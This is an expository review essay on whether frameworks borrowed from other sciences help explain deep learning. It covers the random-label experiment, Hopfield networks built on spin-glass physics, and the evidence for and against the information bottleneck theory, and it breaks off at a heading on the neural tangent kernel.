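# When does a borrowed scientific framework help explain deep learning?

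## What is a borrowed framework, and what would it have to explain?

Deep learning is a way of making computer programs by adjusting the numerical parameters of a neural network until its outputs fit a set of examples. It underlies image recognition, machine translation and language models. Engineers found most of its successful methods by trial and error, and no general theory yet explains why those methods work as well as they do. Many researchers have looked for one in sciences that already had mathematics for describing large systems or information. A *borrowed framework* is a set of concepts and mathematics that researchers developed for one subject and then applied to neural networks. To judge such a framework, a reader needs some idea of what a network is, what is puzzling about it, and how ideas pass from one science to another.

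### Networks and training

A network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron takes the numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The *width* of a layer is the number of neurons in it, and the *depth* of a network is the number of layers. The whole network is a formula that turns an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, into an output, such as a score for each of ten labels. The weights determine which function the formula computes.

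Training requires a *loss*, a number that measures how far the outputs on the training examples lie from the right answers. *Gradient descent* lowers the loss in small steps. At each step the computer calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and then shifts all the weights in the direction that reduces it. If θ stands for the full list of weights and L for the loss, the rule is

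θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ),

where ∇L is the list of those rates of change and η, the *learning rate*, sets the size of the step. Practitioners start from random weights and usually estimate ∇L from a small random batch of examples, a variant with the name stochastic gradient descent.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers can record every weight, gradient and loss value during training, a more complete record than most sciences have of their subject. The paper argues that deep learning is nevertheless hard to explain because a great many weights interact nonlinearly and nobody has found a simple way to characterise the structure of the data. Since the measurements are available, researchers have little excuse for leaving a framework for deep learning untested.

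Three things need explaining. The first is why training succeeds. The loss of a deep network is not a single smooth bowl, so there is no general mathematical guarantee that small downhill steps will lead to a good solution, yet they usually do. The second is *generalisation*, the network's performance on data not used in training. The third is representation, which covers what the inner layers learn to compute and why networks learn those features and not others. Generalisation has drawn the most theory, partly because it already had a well-developed account and a 2016 experiment showed how little that account covered.

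### The random-label experiment

The account was statistical learning theory, which *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) states clearly. A trained classifier has an error rate on its training examples and a true error rate on fresh examples from the same source, and the difference between them is the generalisation gap. The theory bounds this gap using the *capacity* of the class of functions from which the learner chooses, meaning how flexibly the class can fit arbitrary labels. One measure of capacity, the VC dimension, is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every possible assignment of two labels. If the capacity is finite, then with enough examples every function in the class will probably have a training error close to its true error, so a low training error is good evidence of a low true error. For a given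 amount of data, this guarantee weakens as capacity grows, and there is no guarantee if capacity is infinite.

Networks with more weights than training examples looked far too flexible for this theory. The obvious reply was that training reaches only a small, simple part of what the architecture could express. *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a retrospective essay on the LessWrong forum, describes cautious optimism in early 2016 that someone would find the right measure of that simplicity.

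Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested the reply in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 images for training, and replaced every training label with a random one. They then trained four ordinary networks on these labels, with the same settings they had used for the true ones. Two were convolutional networks, the type then standard for images (small versions of the Inception and AlexNet designs), and two were plain stacks of fully connected layers. The table gives their results without *regularisation*, the usual devices for discouraging overfitting. All four networks also reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels.

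| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100.0% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100.0% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Guessing among ten classes gives 10% accuracy. The networks had fitted labels that contained no pattern to learn, and doing so was not very hard. By the forum essay's reading of the curves, it took between 1.5 and 3.5 times as long as with true labels. Networks also fitted images made of random noise. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes, a full-size Inception network reached 95.2% training accuracy on random labels without retuning.

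If a standard bound depends only on the architecture, the number of examples and the training algorithm, it must be the same for the random and true labels, because none of these changed between the two runs. On random labels, the small Inception network had a gap of about 90 percentage points between training and test accuracy, so a valid bound must allow for a gap at least that large. On the true labels, the actual gap was about 14 points, but the same bound cannot guarantee test accuracy better than guessing.

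Zhang and colleagues examined the measures in use. Rademacher complexity is the average, over random labels of +1 and −1, of the best agreement that any function in the class can reach, so almost by definition it measures the ability to fit random labels. For these networks it should be close to its maximum of 1, which gives only a trivial bound. VC dimension has the same problem. Uniform stability measures how much the outcome of training can depend on a single example. It is a property of the algorithm alone, so it cannot distinguish the run that generalised from the run that did not.

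Regularisation could not account for the difference either, because the small Inception network generalised almost as well without it. The network reached 89.05% accuracy on the test set with random cropping of the images and a penalty on large weights, and 85.75% with neither.

None of this refutes a theorem. Sterkenburg and colleagues stress that a simple class is necessary for a *guarantee* that holds whatever the source of the data, and that a complex class may still do well on the data that occur in practice. The experiment ruled out the explanation that networks generalise because training confines them to a simple class, but some bounds that take the data into account are still consistent with it. Later work showed that kernel machines, an older and mathematically simpler kind of learner, also generalise after fitting their training data perfectly. It also found that in several kinds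 of model, test error falls as the model grows, rises near the size at which the model can just fit every example, and then falls again, a pattern that researchers call double descent.

The most popular replacement is that gradient descent inherently tends to find simple solutions among all those that fit. For linear models, gradient descent started from zero provably ends at the perfectly fitting solution with the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). But Zhang and colleagues found that the norm does not track generalisation. On handwritten digits, a preprocessing step raised the norm of the solution from about 220 to 390 and halved the test error. Sterkenburg and colleagues object more generally that the old theory had a theorem connecting the simplicity of a class to generalisation, whereas the new accounts call an individual solution simple without a theorem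 connecting that property to generalisation.

Optimisation stayed easy even when generalisation was impossible, so whatever makes training succeed cannot by itself be what makes trained networks generalise. A framework may therefore explain one and not the other. An explanation of generalisation also has to involve the data, which the standard bounds left out by design. This left room for other sciences, several of which had long-established methods for calculating what typically happens in a large system rather than what could happen in the worst case.

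### How ideas travel between sciences

Philosophers have studied this kind of borrowing as analogy and as template. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out the vocabulary for analogy. This vocabulary goes back to John Maynard Keynes, and Mary Hesse developed it for scientific models in the 1960s. An analogy relates a well-understood source to a target that is not well understood. The *positive analogy* is the set of properties they are known to share, the *negative analogy* is the set of known differences, and the *neutral analogy* is the set of properties of the source that may or may not have a counterpart in the target. New knowledge could come from the neutral analogy, because researchers can investigate whether the target has a counterpart to each of these properties.

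Counting resemblances is a poor way to judge an analogy. Peter Achinstein noted that "has the same colour as", applied to swans, follows the same formal rules as "is congruent with", applied to line segments. Swans of the same colour tend to gather in groups, but nobody would conclude that congruent line segments do. Hesse therefore required that the relations within the source be causal, and that the target have all of the source's essential properties. Heat seemed to flow like a fluid until physicists discovered that it is not conserved. Conservation was central to the theory of fluids, so the analogy no longer met Hesse's standard.

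Paul Bartha reduced the requirements to two. The first is a *prior association*, a clear connection in the source between the shared properties and the further property one hopes to carry over. The second is *potential for generalisation* (unrelated to generalisation to test data), which means there is some reason to think the same connection could hold in the target and no critical difference that would block it. An argument that meets both conditions makes its conclusion plausible enough to be worth testing, but does not replace the test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of nineteenth-century physicists who treated atoms as tuning forks and searched the spectral lines for harmonic patterns, until quantum theory explained the lines in an entirely different way. It also describes a worse possible outcome, in which an unproductive analogy becomes entrenched because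 researchers keep producing data that conform to it.

Paul Humphreys explained borrowing in terms of *templates*, mathematical forms that scientists detach from their first subject and reuse in others. For example, substituting the force of a spring, F = −kx, into Newton's second law, F = ma, gives a template for oscillating systems. Humphreys held that templates spread because they are general and tractable, meaning that people can calculate with them. On this view, the new system often doesn't need to resemble the old one, because the template's assumptions are explicit and a scientist can check directly whether the new system satisfies them.

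The philosophers Knuuttila and Loettgers (2014), in *Magnets, spins, and neurons*, reply that equations rarely spread between fields on their own. The templates that spread furthest come with a general idea of what kind of behaviour the equations describe, which leads scientists to see a new system as a candidate. They call the combination of equations and idea a *model template*. The equations often become tractable later, because people develop the methods once they care about the model. Their main case is also the founding case of physics in neural networks.

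### From magnets to a memory network

The Ising model, which Ernst Ising analysed in 1925, is a drastically simplified magnet. It has N atomic magnets, or spins, each pointing up (Sᵢ = +1) or down (Sᵢ = −1). A coupling Jᵢⱼ gives the strength of the interaction between spins i and j, and the energy of an arrangement is

E = −½ Σ Jᵢⱼ Sᵢ Sⱼ,

where the sum runs over all pairs of different spins. In the original model only neighbours interact, and every coupling has the same positive value, so energy is lowest when neighbours agree. Heat works against agreement. In two or more dimensions there is a critical temperature below which the spins line up and the material becomes a magnet, and above which the overall magnetisation vanishes. Such an abrupt change in collective behaviour, as a control parameter passes a critical value, is a *phase transition*. By the 1960s physicists valued the model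 less as a description of iron than as a general account of how order can spread through a system whose parts interact only locally.

Modelling spin glasses, which are alloys with a few magnetic atoms scattered through them, required different couplings. David Sherrington and Scott Kirkpatrick kept the energy function but let every spin interact with every other and drew the coupling strengths at random, as Quanta Magazine's *The Strange Physics That Gave Birth to AI* recounts. Some couplings favour agreement and others disagreement, and in general no arrangement of spins satisfies them all. The energy landscape is rugged, with many valleys instead of two orderly low-energy states, and where the system comes to rest depends on where it starts.

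The physicist John Hopfield used those valleys to model memory. People can recall a whole item from a fragment, such as a song from one line. A system that rolls downhill into the nearest valley does something similar, provided that the valleys are in the right places. *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982) describes a network in which each neuron is either firing (Vᵢ = 1) or silent (Vᵢ = 0), and Tᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i. At random moments, each neuron adds up its input, Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ Vⱼ, and switches to 1 if the sum is above zero or to 0 if it is below.

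If the connections are symmetric (Tᵢⱼ = Tⱼᵢ), the Ising energy carries over with T in place of J and V in place of S. When neuron i changes by ΔVᵢ, the energy changes by

ΔE = −ΔVᵢ Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ Vⱼ.

A positive input can only switch the neuron on, and a negative input can only switch it off. In both cases ΔVᵢ has the same sign as the sum, so the energy falls. Because there are finitely many states, the network must come to rest in a local minimum.

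To put the minima in the right places, Hopfield set the connections from the patterns to be stored, numbered s = 1 to n:

Tᵢⱼ = Σₛ (2Vᵢˢ − 1)(2Vⱼˢ − 1).

Each pattern strengthens the connection between two neurons that are in the same state and weakens it between two that are in different states. This resembles Donald Hebb's hypothesis about how synapses learn.

When a network of N neurons storing n patterns is in one of those patterns, the input to each neuron has two parts. One part holds the neuron in its correct state and has an average size of N/2. The other is random, comes from the other patterns, and has a typical size of √((n − 1)N/2). An error occurs when the random part opposes the first part and is larger. For large networks the ratio of the two depends only on n/N, so the number of patterns a network can store should grow in proportion to the number of neurons. For 100 neurons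 and 10 patterns, Hopfield calculated an error probability of 0.0091 per neuron, and hence a probability of about 0.40 that a pattern survives without any error. The simulated figure was 0.6. With 5 patterns, nearly all were stable. With 15, about half drifted to states with fewer than five errors, and the rest ended up in very different states. Hopfield put the limit at about 0.15N patterns, and runs with 30 and 100 neurons agreed with the proportionality. Two small sizes are weak evidence for a claim about all large N, and physicists worked on the analytical problem in the years that followed.

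The storage estimate uses very little of the physics of magnets. It is a signal-to-noise calculation that an engineer could make for any rule of this type. This makes it an early example of a *simple rival*, an explanation of the same result that doesn't use the borrowed framework. The energy function, with its proof that the network settles, did come from physics, as did the expectation that a system with mixed couplings would have many stable states.

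In Bartha's terms, the prior association was the link between mixed, symmetric couplings and many stable states. Connections between real neurons are not symmetric, which called this link into question because the proof requires symmetry. Hopfield tried random asymmetric connections in networks of 30 neurons and found that the behaviour changed only modestly. Most runs still ended in one of a few stable states, while some fell into a short cycle or wandered within a small region.

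In *Magnetized Memories*, Knuuttila and Loettgers use Hopfield's case to argue against Humphreys. They argue that Hopfield could not have checked the template's assumptions one by one, because physical notions such as temperature and phase transition correspond to no measured property of neural networks. In their account, the idea of collective behaviour guided the transfer. This is convincing as a history of how Hopfield arrived at his model, but Humphreys's demand is still the better standard of evidence. A shared concept can show a scientist where to look, but it cannot show that the assumptions of a calculation hold in the new system.

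Hopfield's success is also a poor model for explaining deep learning because he was designing a new network rather than explaining an existing one. Physicists normally start from given interactions and look for the minima, but as the physicist Haim Sompolinsky observes in Physics Today's *Nobel Prize highlights neural networks’ physics roots* (2024), Hopfield's 1982 paper started from the minima he wanted and asked which interactions would produce them. He could make the connections symmetric because the design was his. This was a real achievement, and *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology* (Yampolskaya and Mehta, 2025) describes how the template has since been applied to the differentiation of cells and the self-assembly of molecules. But when a theorist wants to know why an image classifier generalises, engineers have already chosen the architecture and gradient descent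 has set the weights, so the theorist cannot design the network to satisfy the assumptions of a borrowed calculation.

### What an import can supply

Hopfield's paper contains four things that discussions of borrowed frameworks often run together.

The most modest kind of borrowed framework is a *vocabulary*. Words like energy, valley and landscape can suggest questions, but nothing measurable follows from the words alone. Simon and colleagues draw a similar parallel for modern networks, in which training is a kind of motion, gradients mediate the forces and the loss acts as a potential. They add that a theory of learning must also make quantitative claims that simple experiments can verify. A theory is *decorative* if it only redescribes known behaviour in borrowed terms, without changing what anyone expects to measure.

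A *retrodiction* derives a result from a theory when that result is already known. For example, simulations had shown that about half the memories failed at 15 patterns, and Hopfield's noise calculation accounted for this. Retrodictions have some value, but a theorist who knows the answer can adjust the assumptions until the theory produces it, and a simple rival theory may produce it too.

A prediction is *checkable* if it concerns a measurable property of a network and a feasible experiment could show it to be false. The prediction that the number of stored patterns is proportional to the number of neurons was checkable, because a simulation of a larger network could have contradicted it.

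Finally, a borrowed framework can supply a *usable method* that people can apply whether or not the accompanying theory is right. Hopfield's storage rule, for example, is a recipe for an associative memory, and it works to the extent that the network recalls the stored patterns. Conversely, a framework's correct prediction may be of no help to an engineer.

Researchers have tried to supply one or more of these for deep learning using five families of framework. Information theory treats the layers of a network as a channel, to measure how much each layer retains about the input and the label. Kernel methods approximate a very wide network with a much simpler learner that compares inputs using a fixed measure of similarity. Statistical physics calculates the typical behaviour of networks with many weights by averaging over random weights or random data, as it does for spins. Dynamical systems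 theory treats training as a path through the space of weights, to study where that path is stable, speeds up or stalls. Complexity science compares networks with other large interacting systems, looking for shared features such as abilities that appear suddenly with size, behaviour near a phase transition, and *power laws*, in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another.

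## Do networks learn by compressing their inputs, as information bottleneck theory says?

Information theory offers an account of generalisation that involves the data. On this account, a network generalises because its layers discard most of the information in an input and keep the part that helps to predict the label. For example, a network that discards information about the carpet in a photograph of a cat cannot use the carpet to predict the label. The computer scientist Naftali Tishby and his colleagues turned this idea into claims about measurable quantities, and the dispute that followed was largely about what the measurements meant.

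### Entropy, mutual information and the bottleneck

Claude Shannon founded information theory in 1948 to work out how many bits it takes to send a message over a noisy channel. Its basic quantity is *entropy*, the uncertainty about a variable X whose values x occur with probabilities p(x):

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

*Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Shwartz-Ziv, 2022) explains that the entropy of a variable is roughly the smallest number of yes-or-no questions needed to determine its value. A variable with eight equally likely values has an entropy of 3 bits, and a variable with only one possible value has an entropy of zero.

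*Mutual information* is the amount by that uncertainty falls when one learns the value of another variable, T:

I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T),

where H(X|T) is the uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows T. Mutual information is zero if the two variables are independent, and equals H(X) if T determines X. It stays the same under any reversible relabelling or rescaling of either variable, which seemed to make it a common currency for comparing very different networks. It also obeys the *data processing inequality*: processing T cannot add information about X. Each layer of a simple network computes only from the layer before, so information about the input and the label can only stay level or fall from one layer to the next.

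Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek introduced the *information bottleneck* in 1999 as a variant of the theory of lossy compression. Ordinary lossy compression needs a rule for how bad each kind of error is. The bottleneck replaces the rule with a second variable, Y, and the only loss that matters is lost information about Y. Given an input X and a label Y, the method looks for a summary T that minimises

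I(X;T) − β I(T;Y).

The first term penalises information kept about the input, and the second rewards information about the label. The number β sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. A small β favours drastic compression, while a large β favours keeping everything that helps to predict the label. Across all possible summaries, the best achievable pairs of values form a curve.

### The claims about deep learning

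Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, proposed treating each layer of a network as a summary T. A researcher can then plot each layer on the *information plane*, a chart with I(X;T) on one axis and I(T;Y) on the other, and compare its position with the optimal curve.

Tishby and Zaslavsky also argued that compression is "necessary for generalization". They started from an earlier theorem about estimating information from a limited sample. If the summary has K possible values, there are |Y| labels and the sample contains n examples, the error in estimating I(T;Y) can be on the order of K|Y|/√n. They then replaced K with 2 to the power I(X;T), the effective number of values, so that each bit of compression halves the possible error. This replacement is an approximation, since the theorem is about K itself. They did not expect ordinary training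 to reach the optimum, but hoped that new algorithms would get closer.

Two years later, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) made much stronger claims in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, where they measured the information plane during training. Their inputs were the 4,096 possible strings of 12 binary digits, each with a yes-or-no label. The network had 12 inputs, hidden layers of 10, 7, 5, 4 and 3 neurons, and two outputs. The hidden neurons used tanh, an S-shaped function that flattens out, or *saturates*, near −1 and 1. To calculate the information, they divided the range from −1 to 1 into 30 equal bins and recorded only which bin contained each neuron's output.

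They drew three conclusions, which later critics tested separately:

1. Training has two phases. In a short *fitting* phase, the layers gain information about both the input and the label. In a much longer *compression* phase, they lose information about the input.
2. The randomness of stochastic gradient descent drives the compression. Early in training, the average gradient is large compared with its variation from batch to batch, so the weights drift in a consistent direction. Later the variation dominates and the weights diffuse at random, which makes the layers forget details of the input.
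3. Compression causes the good generalisation of deep networks.

All three predictions can be tested, unlike talk of "extracting relevant features". They also offered a single mechanism linking optimisation, representation and generalisation.

### Why the result depends on the bins

At any point in training, an ordinary network always gives the same output for the same input, so the true value of I(X;T) is useless for tracking what the network has learned.

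If the inputs vary continuously, a neuron's output is a real number with unlimited digits, which can specify the input to unlimited precision, so the mutual information I(X;T) is infinite. If the inputs come from a finite list, as in the 2017 experiment, different inputs produce different activity in every layer for almost every setting of the weights, because the tanh function never gives the same output for two different arguments. Each layer then identifies the input exactly, so I(X;T) equals H(X), which is 12 bits for 4,096 equally likely strings, before, during and after training. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) conclude in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that the rises and falls in the earlier plots must have been estimation errors, because the true value does not change.

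A single neuron is enough to show how bins produce such a curve. The neuron outputs tanh(wx), where w is its weight and x is one of eight equally likely inputs, ±1/8, ±3/8, ±5/8 and ±7/8. Sixteen equal bins, each 1/8 wide, cover the range of outputs. Because the neuron is deterministic, the measured information is the entropy of the bin number.

| Weight w | Outputs for the four positive inputs | Bits, with equal bins on the output | Bits, with equal bins on wx | True bits |
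|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.012, 0.037, 0.062, 0.087 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.124, 0.358, 0.555, 0.704 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.358, 0.809, 0.954, 0.990 | 2.5 | 1 | 3 |
| 20 | 0.987 and three values above 0.999999 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

With a weight of 1, the eight outputs land in eight different bins, which gives 3 bits. With a weight of 20, all the positive inputs land in the top bin and all the negative ones in the bottom bin, so the bin number reveals only the sign of the input, which is 1 bit. The eight outputs still differ from one another, so a sufficiently precise observer could recover every input from them.

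As the weight grows, the measured information rises from 1 bit to 3 and then falls back to 1. This looks like a fitting phase followed by a compression phase, but the neuron has no task and has learned nothing. The fourth column uses 16 equal bins on the neuron's total input wx, from −24 to 24, instead of on its output. With these bins, the same neuron seems to gain information at the end.

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues found the same thing in the original network in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019), an expanded version of a 2018 conference paper. When they spaced the bins evenly along each neuron's total input, compression disappeared from most layers. When they used bins as fine as the computer's number format, most layers stayed at 12 bits throughout training, and only the smallest and highest layers lost any information, near the very end.

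An estimator can therefore create the effect it seems to measure. Researchers can test for this by keeping the network the same and changing the estimator. If the result changes direction, it is at least partly due to the estimator.

### Is there a compression phase?

If the single-neuron example generalizes, compression should appear only when neurons saturate at both ends. Weights in a tanh network usually start small. Tanh is almost a straight line near zero, so the weights have to grow before the network can compute more than linear functions. Saxe and colleagues tested the idea by replacing tanh with the *rectified linear unit*, or ReLU, which outputs zero for negative arguments and leaves positive ones unchanged. ReLU is much more common in practice and has no upper limit. When they divided the whole range of activity into 100 bins, the information about the input in the ReLU layers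 rose and never fell.

Saxe and colleagues found the same result when they trained larger networks on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and replaced simple binning with an estimator that treats each activity as if it carried a little Gaussian noise. The tanh layers compressed and the ReLU layers did not, although the digit experiment was a single training run. On the original task, a function that saturates more gently than tanh gave milder compression, and a smoothed version of ReLU gave none.

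Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied while the critical paper was still under public review. They titled their reply, which Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021) quote in *Information Bottleneck*, "Data falsifying the claims of this ICLR submission all together". They wrote that the critics "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly" and presented a ReLU network that went through both phases. Saxe and colleagues tried two more estimators and still found no compression. Another group later tested the ReLU example with a new estimator and saw both phases.

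The defenders had a point about the bins. Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, noticed that the largest activity in a ReLU network can differ by a factor of a hundred between layers and stages of training. If one fixed range covers every layer and stage, all the activity of a layer with low values may fall into the lowest bin. So they chose new bin edges for each layer at each stage, such that every bin contained the same number of distinct activity levels.

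With these bins, identically designed ReLU networks behaved differently depending on their random starting weights. In some, hidden layers compressed first and fitted afterwards, the reverse of the predicted order. Others only fitted, and in the rest the information hardly changed. The average over 50 starts was nearly flat. Networks with several other activation functions that lack double saturation did compress on average, so double saturation is not the only cause of compression. A weakness of the method is that the bins change during training, and Chelombiev and colleagues acknowledge that they did not derive the method rigorously.

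Lorenzen and colleagues avoided estimation. They *quantised* the networks, rounding each neuron's output to one of 256 levels during training before passing it on. Because the network itself used the rounded values, they could calculate the mutual information exactly. They trained each version of the original network 50 times. With tanh, the last hidden layer compressed, while the earlier ones stayed almost constant. With ReLU, no hidden layer compressed. The output layer, which used a different function, compressed in both versions.

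This is the best evidence on the first claim, and it partly supports both sides. The last tanh layer did compress, at least in a network with rounded activity, so the compression was not just a product of binning afterwards. But compression was not a general feature of training. Exact measurement also showed little compression in more accurate networks. On handwritten digits, a network that narrowed to two neurons showed small compression phases but reached only about 90% accuracy. Wider networks exceeded 95%, and their information stayed at its maximum in every layer but the last, even with activity rounded to 256 levels.

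Lorenzen and colleagues also list the results of earlier experiments, following a 2020 review by Bernhard Geiger. Six studies reported a compression phase, six reported none and nine had mixed results. These counts cannot settle the question, because the studies used different networks and estimators, but they are hard to reconcile with compression being a universal law of training. The evidence for the fitting phase is stronger. It appeared for both tanh and ReLU in the exact measurements, though we would expect information about the label to rise as a network learns to predict it.

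### Compression as clustering

If the true information is constant, something else must make the binned estimate fall. Goldfeld and colleagues identified the cause by studying networks in which mutual information is finite and meaningful. They added a little Gaussian noise to every hidden neuron, in training and in use. The noise makes very similar activities hard to distinguish, so the information falls when the network moves the activities for different inputs towards the same point.

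Because noisy networks differ from ordinary ones, the researchers first checked that moderate noise made little difference. On handwritten digits, networks averaged 50 errors without noise, 50 with noise of standard deviation 0.05, 51 at 0.1, and 2,200 at 0.5. They also built an estimator with a proven limit on its error. For one set of curves, that guarantee required 4 billion samples, but they used 4 million after checking that more made no difference.

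In a noisy version of the original tanh network, the fifth layer's information about the input rose until about the 28th pass through the training data, as the activities for different inputs spread out. From about the 80th pass, the activities began to form clusters, mostly of inputs with the same label, and the information dropped. As the neurons saturated, the clusters moved to opposite corners of the range and tightened. When the researchers added a penalty that kept the weight matrices close to orthonormal, which prevented most neurons from saturating, the clusters did not form and the compression almost vanished.

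Clustering did not require saturation, because a noisy network with no nonlinear function also formed clusters and lost information. Clustering also did not always show up as lower information. Strong noise blurs each group from the start, so the only visible effect is that the groups move apart.

Goldfeld and colleagues then returned to networks without noise and found the same clustering. Because these networks are deterministic, the binned estimate of mutual information is just the entropy of the bins, which is high when activities are spread over many bins and low when they gather in a few. The original plots were labelled as mutual information but had therefore tracked how clustered each layer's activities were. In a convolutional network trained on digits, images of the same digit were closer together than images of different digits in the later layers after a single pass through the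 data. The binned entropy of whole layers barely reflected this clustering and stayed near its maximum even with only two bins per neuron.

Clustering offers a simple alternative to the information-theoretic explanation of the falling curve, using only distances between activities. Measuring it also revealed a change in the digit network that the information estimate could not detect. Clustering does not by itself explain why networks generalise, because a network can cluster its training examples by label and still put new ones in the wrong cluster.

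### Does gradient noise drive it?

The argument for the second claim was borrowed from the physics of diffusion. Once the training error is low, random steps should spread the weights as widely as the low error allows. According to Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, this spread also maximizes the uncertainty about the input that remains once a layer's activity is known. Since H(X) is fixed, greater uncertainty means lower I(X;T).

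Saxe and colleagues object that the argument conflates two kinds of randomness. Diffusion describes how the weights would vary over many training runs, whereas I(X;T) measures how well the activity identifies an input given the weights from a single run. Weights drawn from a wide distribution need not make the inputs hard to tell apart.

Gradient descent on the full training set uses every example at every step, so its updates contain no randomness. Saxe and colleagues trained tanh networks this way and found about as much compression as with random batches, so noise was not necessary for compression. They also found the switch from drift to diffusion in every network they examined, including ReLU and linear networks that never compressed, so the switch was not enough to cause compression.

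No later result among these tests re-establishes the claim, but its supporters kept making it. *The Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Neural Networks*, an invited talk at a March 2018 physics meeting, attributed the optimality of trained networks to relaxation through noisy gradients, and the abstract of Shwartz-Ziv's 2021 thesis still attributes both phases to stochastic gradient descent.

### Does compression cause generalisation?

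If compression caused generalisation, networks that compress should generalise better than similar ones that do not. Saxe and colleagues found networks with all four combinations of compressing or not and generalising or not. The original tanh network compressed and generalised, while the ReLU version generalised without compressing. When they trained the tanh network on only 30% of the data, it compressed but overfitted. A linear network with as many training examples as inputs overfitted badly without compressing. They could calculate mutual information exactly in the linear network by assuming a fixed amount of noise.

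Goldfeld and colleagues' experiments with noisy networks supported the same conclusion. The network that compressed reached 97% test accuracy, and the one trained with a penalty that prevented compression reached 98%. In the network that compressed, the test loss started to rise after about 3,200 passes through the data, while two of the layers were still compressing.

Another objection, which is purely mathematical, is that two networks that compute the same function can have different amounts of measured compression. A linear network with two weights in sequence has the output w₂w₁x. Dividing w₁ by a number c greater than 1 and multiplying w₂ by c leaves the output unchanged for every input, so the network generalises exactly as before. But the activity in the middle is now c times smaller, so if an analyst adds noise of fixed size to it in order to calculate the mutual information, the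 result changes. One of the main attractions of the borrowed framework was that reversible rescaling leaves true mutual information unchanged, but this no longer holds for the measured value once the analyst adds noise or bins the activity.

The 2015 bound does not help here. Each layer of the original tanh network distinguishes all 4,096 inputs, so K is 4,096. With two labels and about 3,300 training examples, K|Y|/√n is about 143, before allowing for the theorem's unspecified constant, while the label contains at most 1 bit. One could apply the bound to the binned activity, but the network doesn't use that to make predictions. When Lorenzen and colleagues limited a network to 16 levels per neuron, it fitted the data less well, which suggests that coarse bins discard information the network needs.

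There is evidence for some narrower links between compression and generalisation. Chelombiev and colleagues found that accuracy correlated significantly with compression in the output layer but not in the hidden layers. They also found that a penalty on large weights made ReLU networks compress strongly and kept their test accuracy rising. This second result fits the theory, but the penalty could equally well produce both effects separately.

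The intuition about the carpet also survives in modified form. Saxe and colleagues gave a linear network 30 inputs that affected the answer and 70 that did not. Information about the irrelevant inputs rose at first and then fell, as good learning requires. But it fell while the network was still fitting the relevant inputs, and the layer's total information about the input showed no compression. Marylou Gabrié and colleagues reached a related result with an entropy formula from statistical physics. A NeurIPS reviewer summarised the result as showing that compression happens even in ReLU networks but is uncorrelated with generalisation.

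### Later versions

Some researchers kept the bottleneck idea but measured a different quantity. *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement* (2017) moves the bottleneck from the activities to the weights and measures how much information they contain about the training data. If the weights are treated as random, this quantity can be finite even when the activities are deterministic. It is also relevant to the random-label experiment, because a network that reproduces random labels for all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images has to store about 3.3 bits per image, or some 166,000 bits in total, whereas labels that follow a pattern can take far fewer. The paper adds a penalty on information in the weights to the loss, predicts a sharp transition between failing to fit random labels and overfitting them, and reports experiments that confirm it. However, this checkable prediction is about training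 with the penalty, while the puzzle was about networks that generalise without one.

The bottleneck can also serve as a training objective. Saxe and colleagues accept that it may be useful in networks with built-in noise or rounding, where a designer can reward compression directly. That would make it a usable method, like Hopfield's storage rule. Shwartz-Ziv's thesis develops a "dual" bottleneck, partly because the original assumes complete knowledge of the joint distribution of inputs and labels and does not address prediction on unseen patterns, which is a considerable limitation for a theory of generalisation.

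*A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) redefines the quantity again, using *synergy*, the predictive information that inputs provide together but not separately. It reports clear compression phases in many settings where the standard measure shows none. This is at first a retrodiction, since the researchers knew what curve they expected the new definition to restore. The new quantity would be more convincing if it predicted, for instance, which of two untested networks would generalise better.

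Other studies have found the original two phases in larger systems. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2023 analysis that found both in VGG16, a large convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) reports them in language models. A model with 7 billion weights first gained information about its output, then lost information about its input and moved towards the theoretical limit on compression. A smaller model completed the first phase but did not approach the limit.

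The difference between model sizes is a new result for the theory to predict. It does not show that compression makes the larger model better, because larger models differ in many other ways. Activities in a standard language model are also continuous and deterministic, so a finite information value that changes during training again reflects how the researchers chose to measure it. These models may also compress less than the theory suggests. *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes that even their late layers contain very rich information, and that *residual connections*, which add a layer's input to its output, tend to inhibit compression. Repeating the language-model measurements on the same saved weights with several levels of assumed noise would show whether the second phase is a property of the model or an artifact of the estimator.

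## What does the neural tangent kernel predict, and where does it fail?

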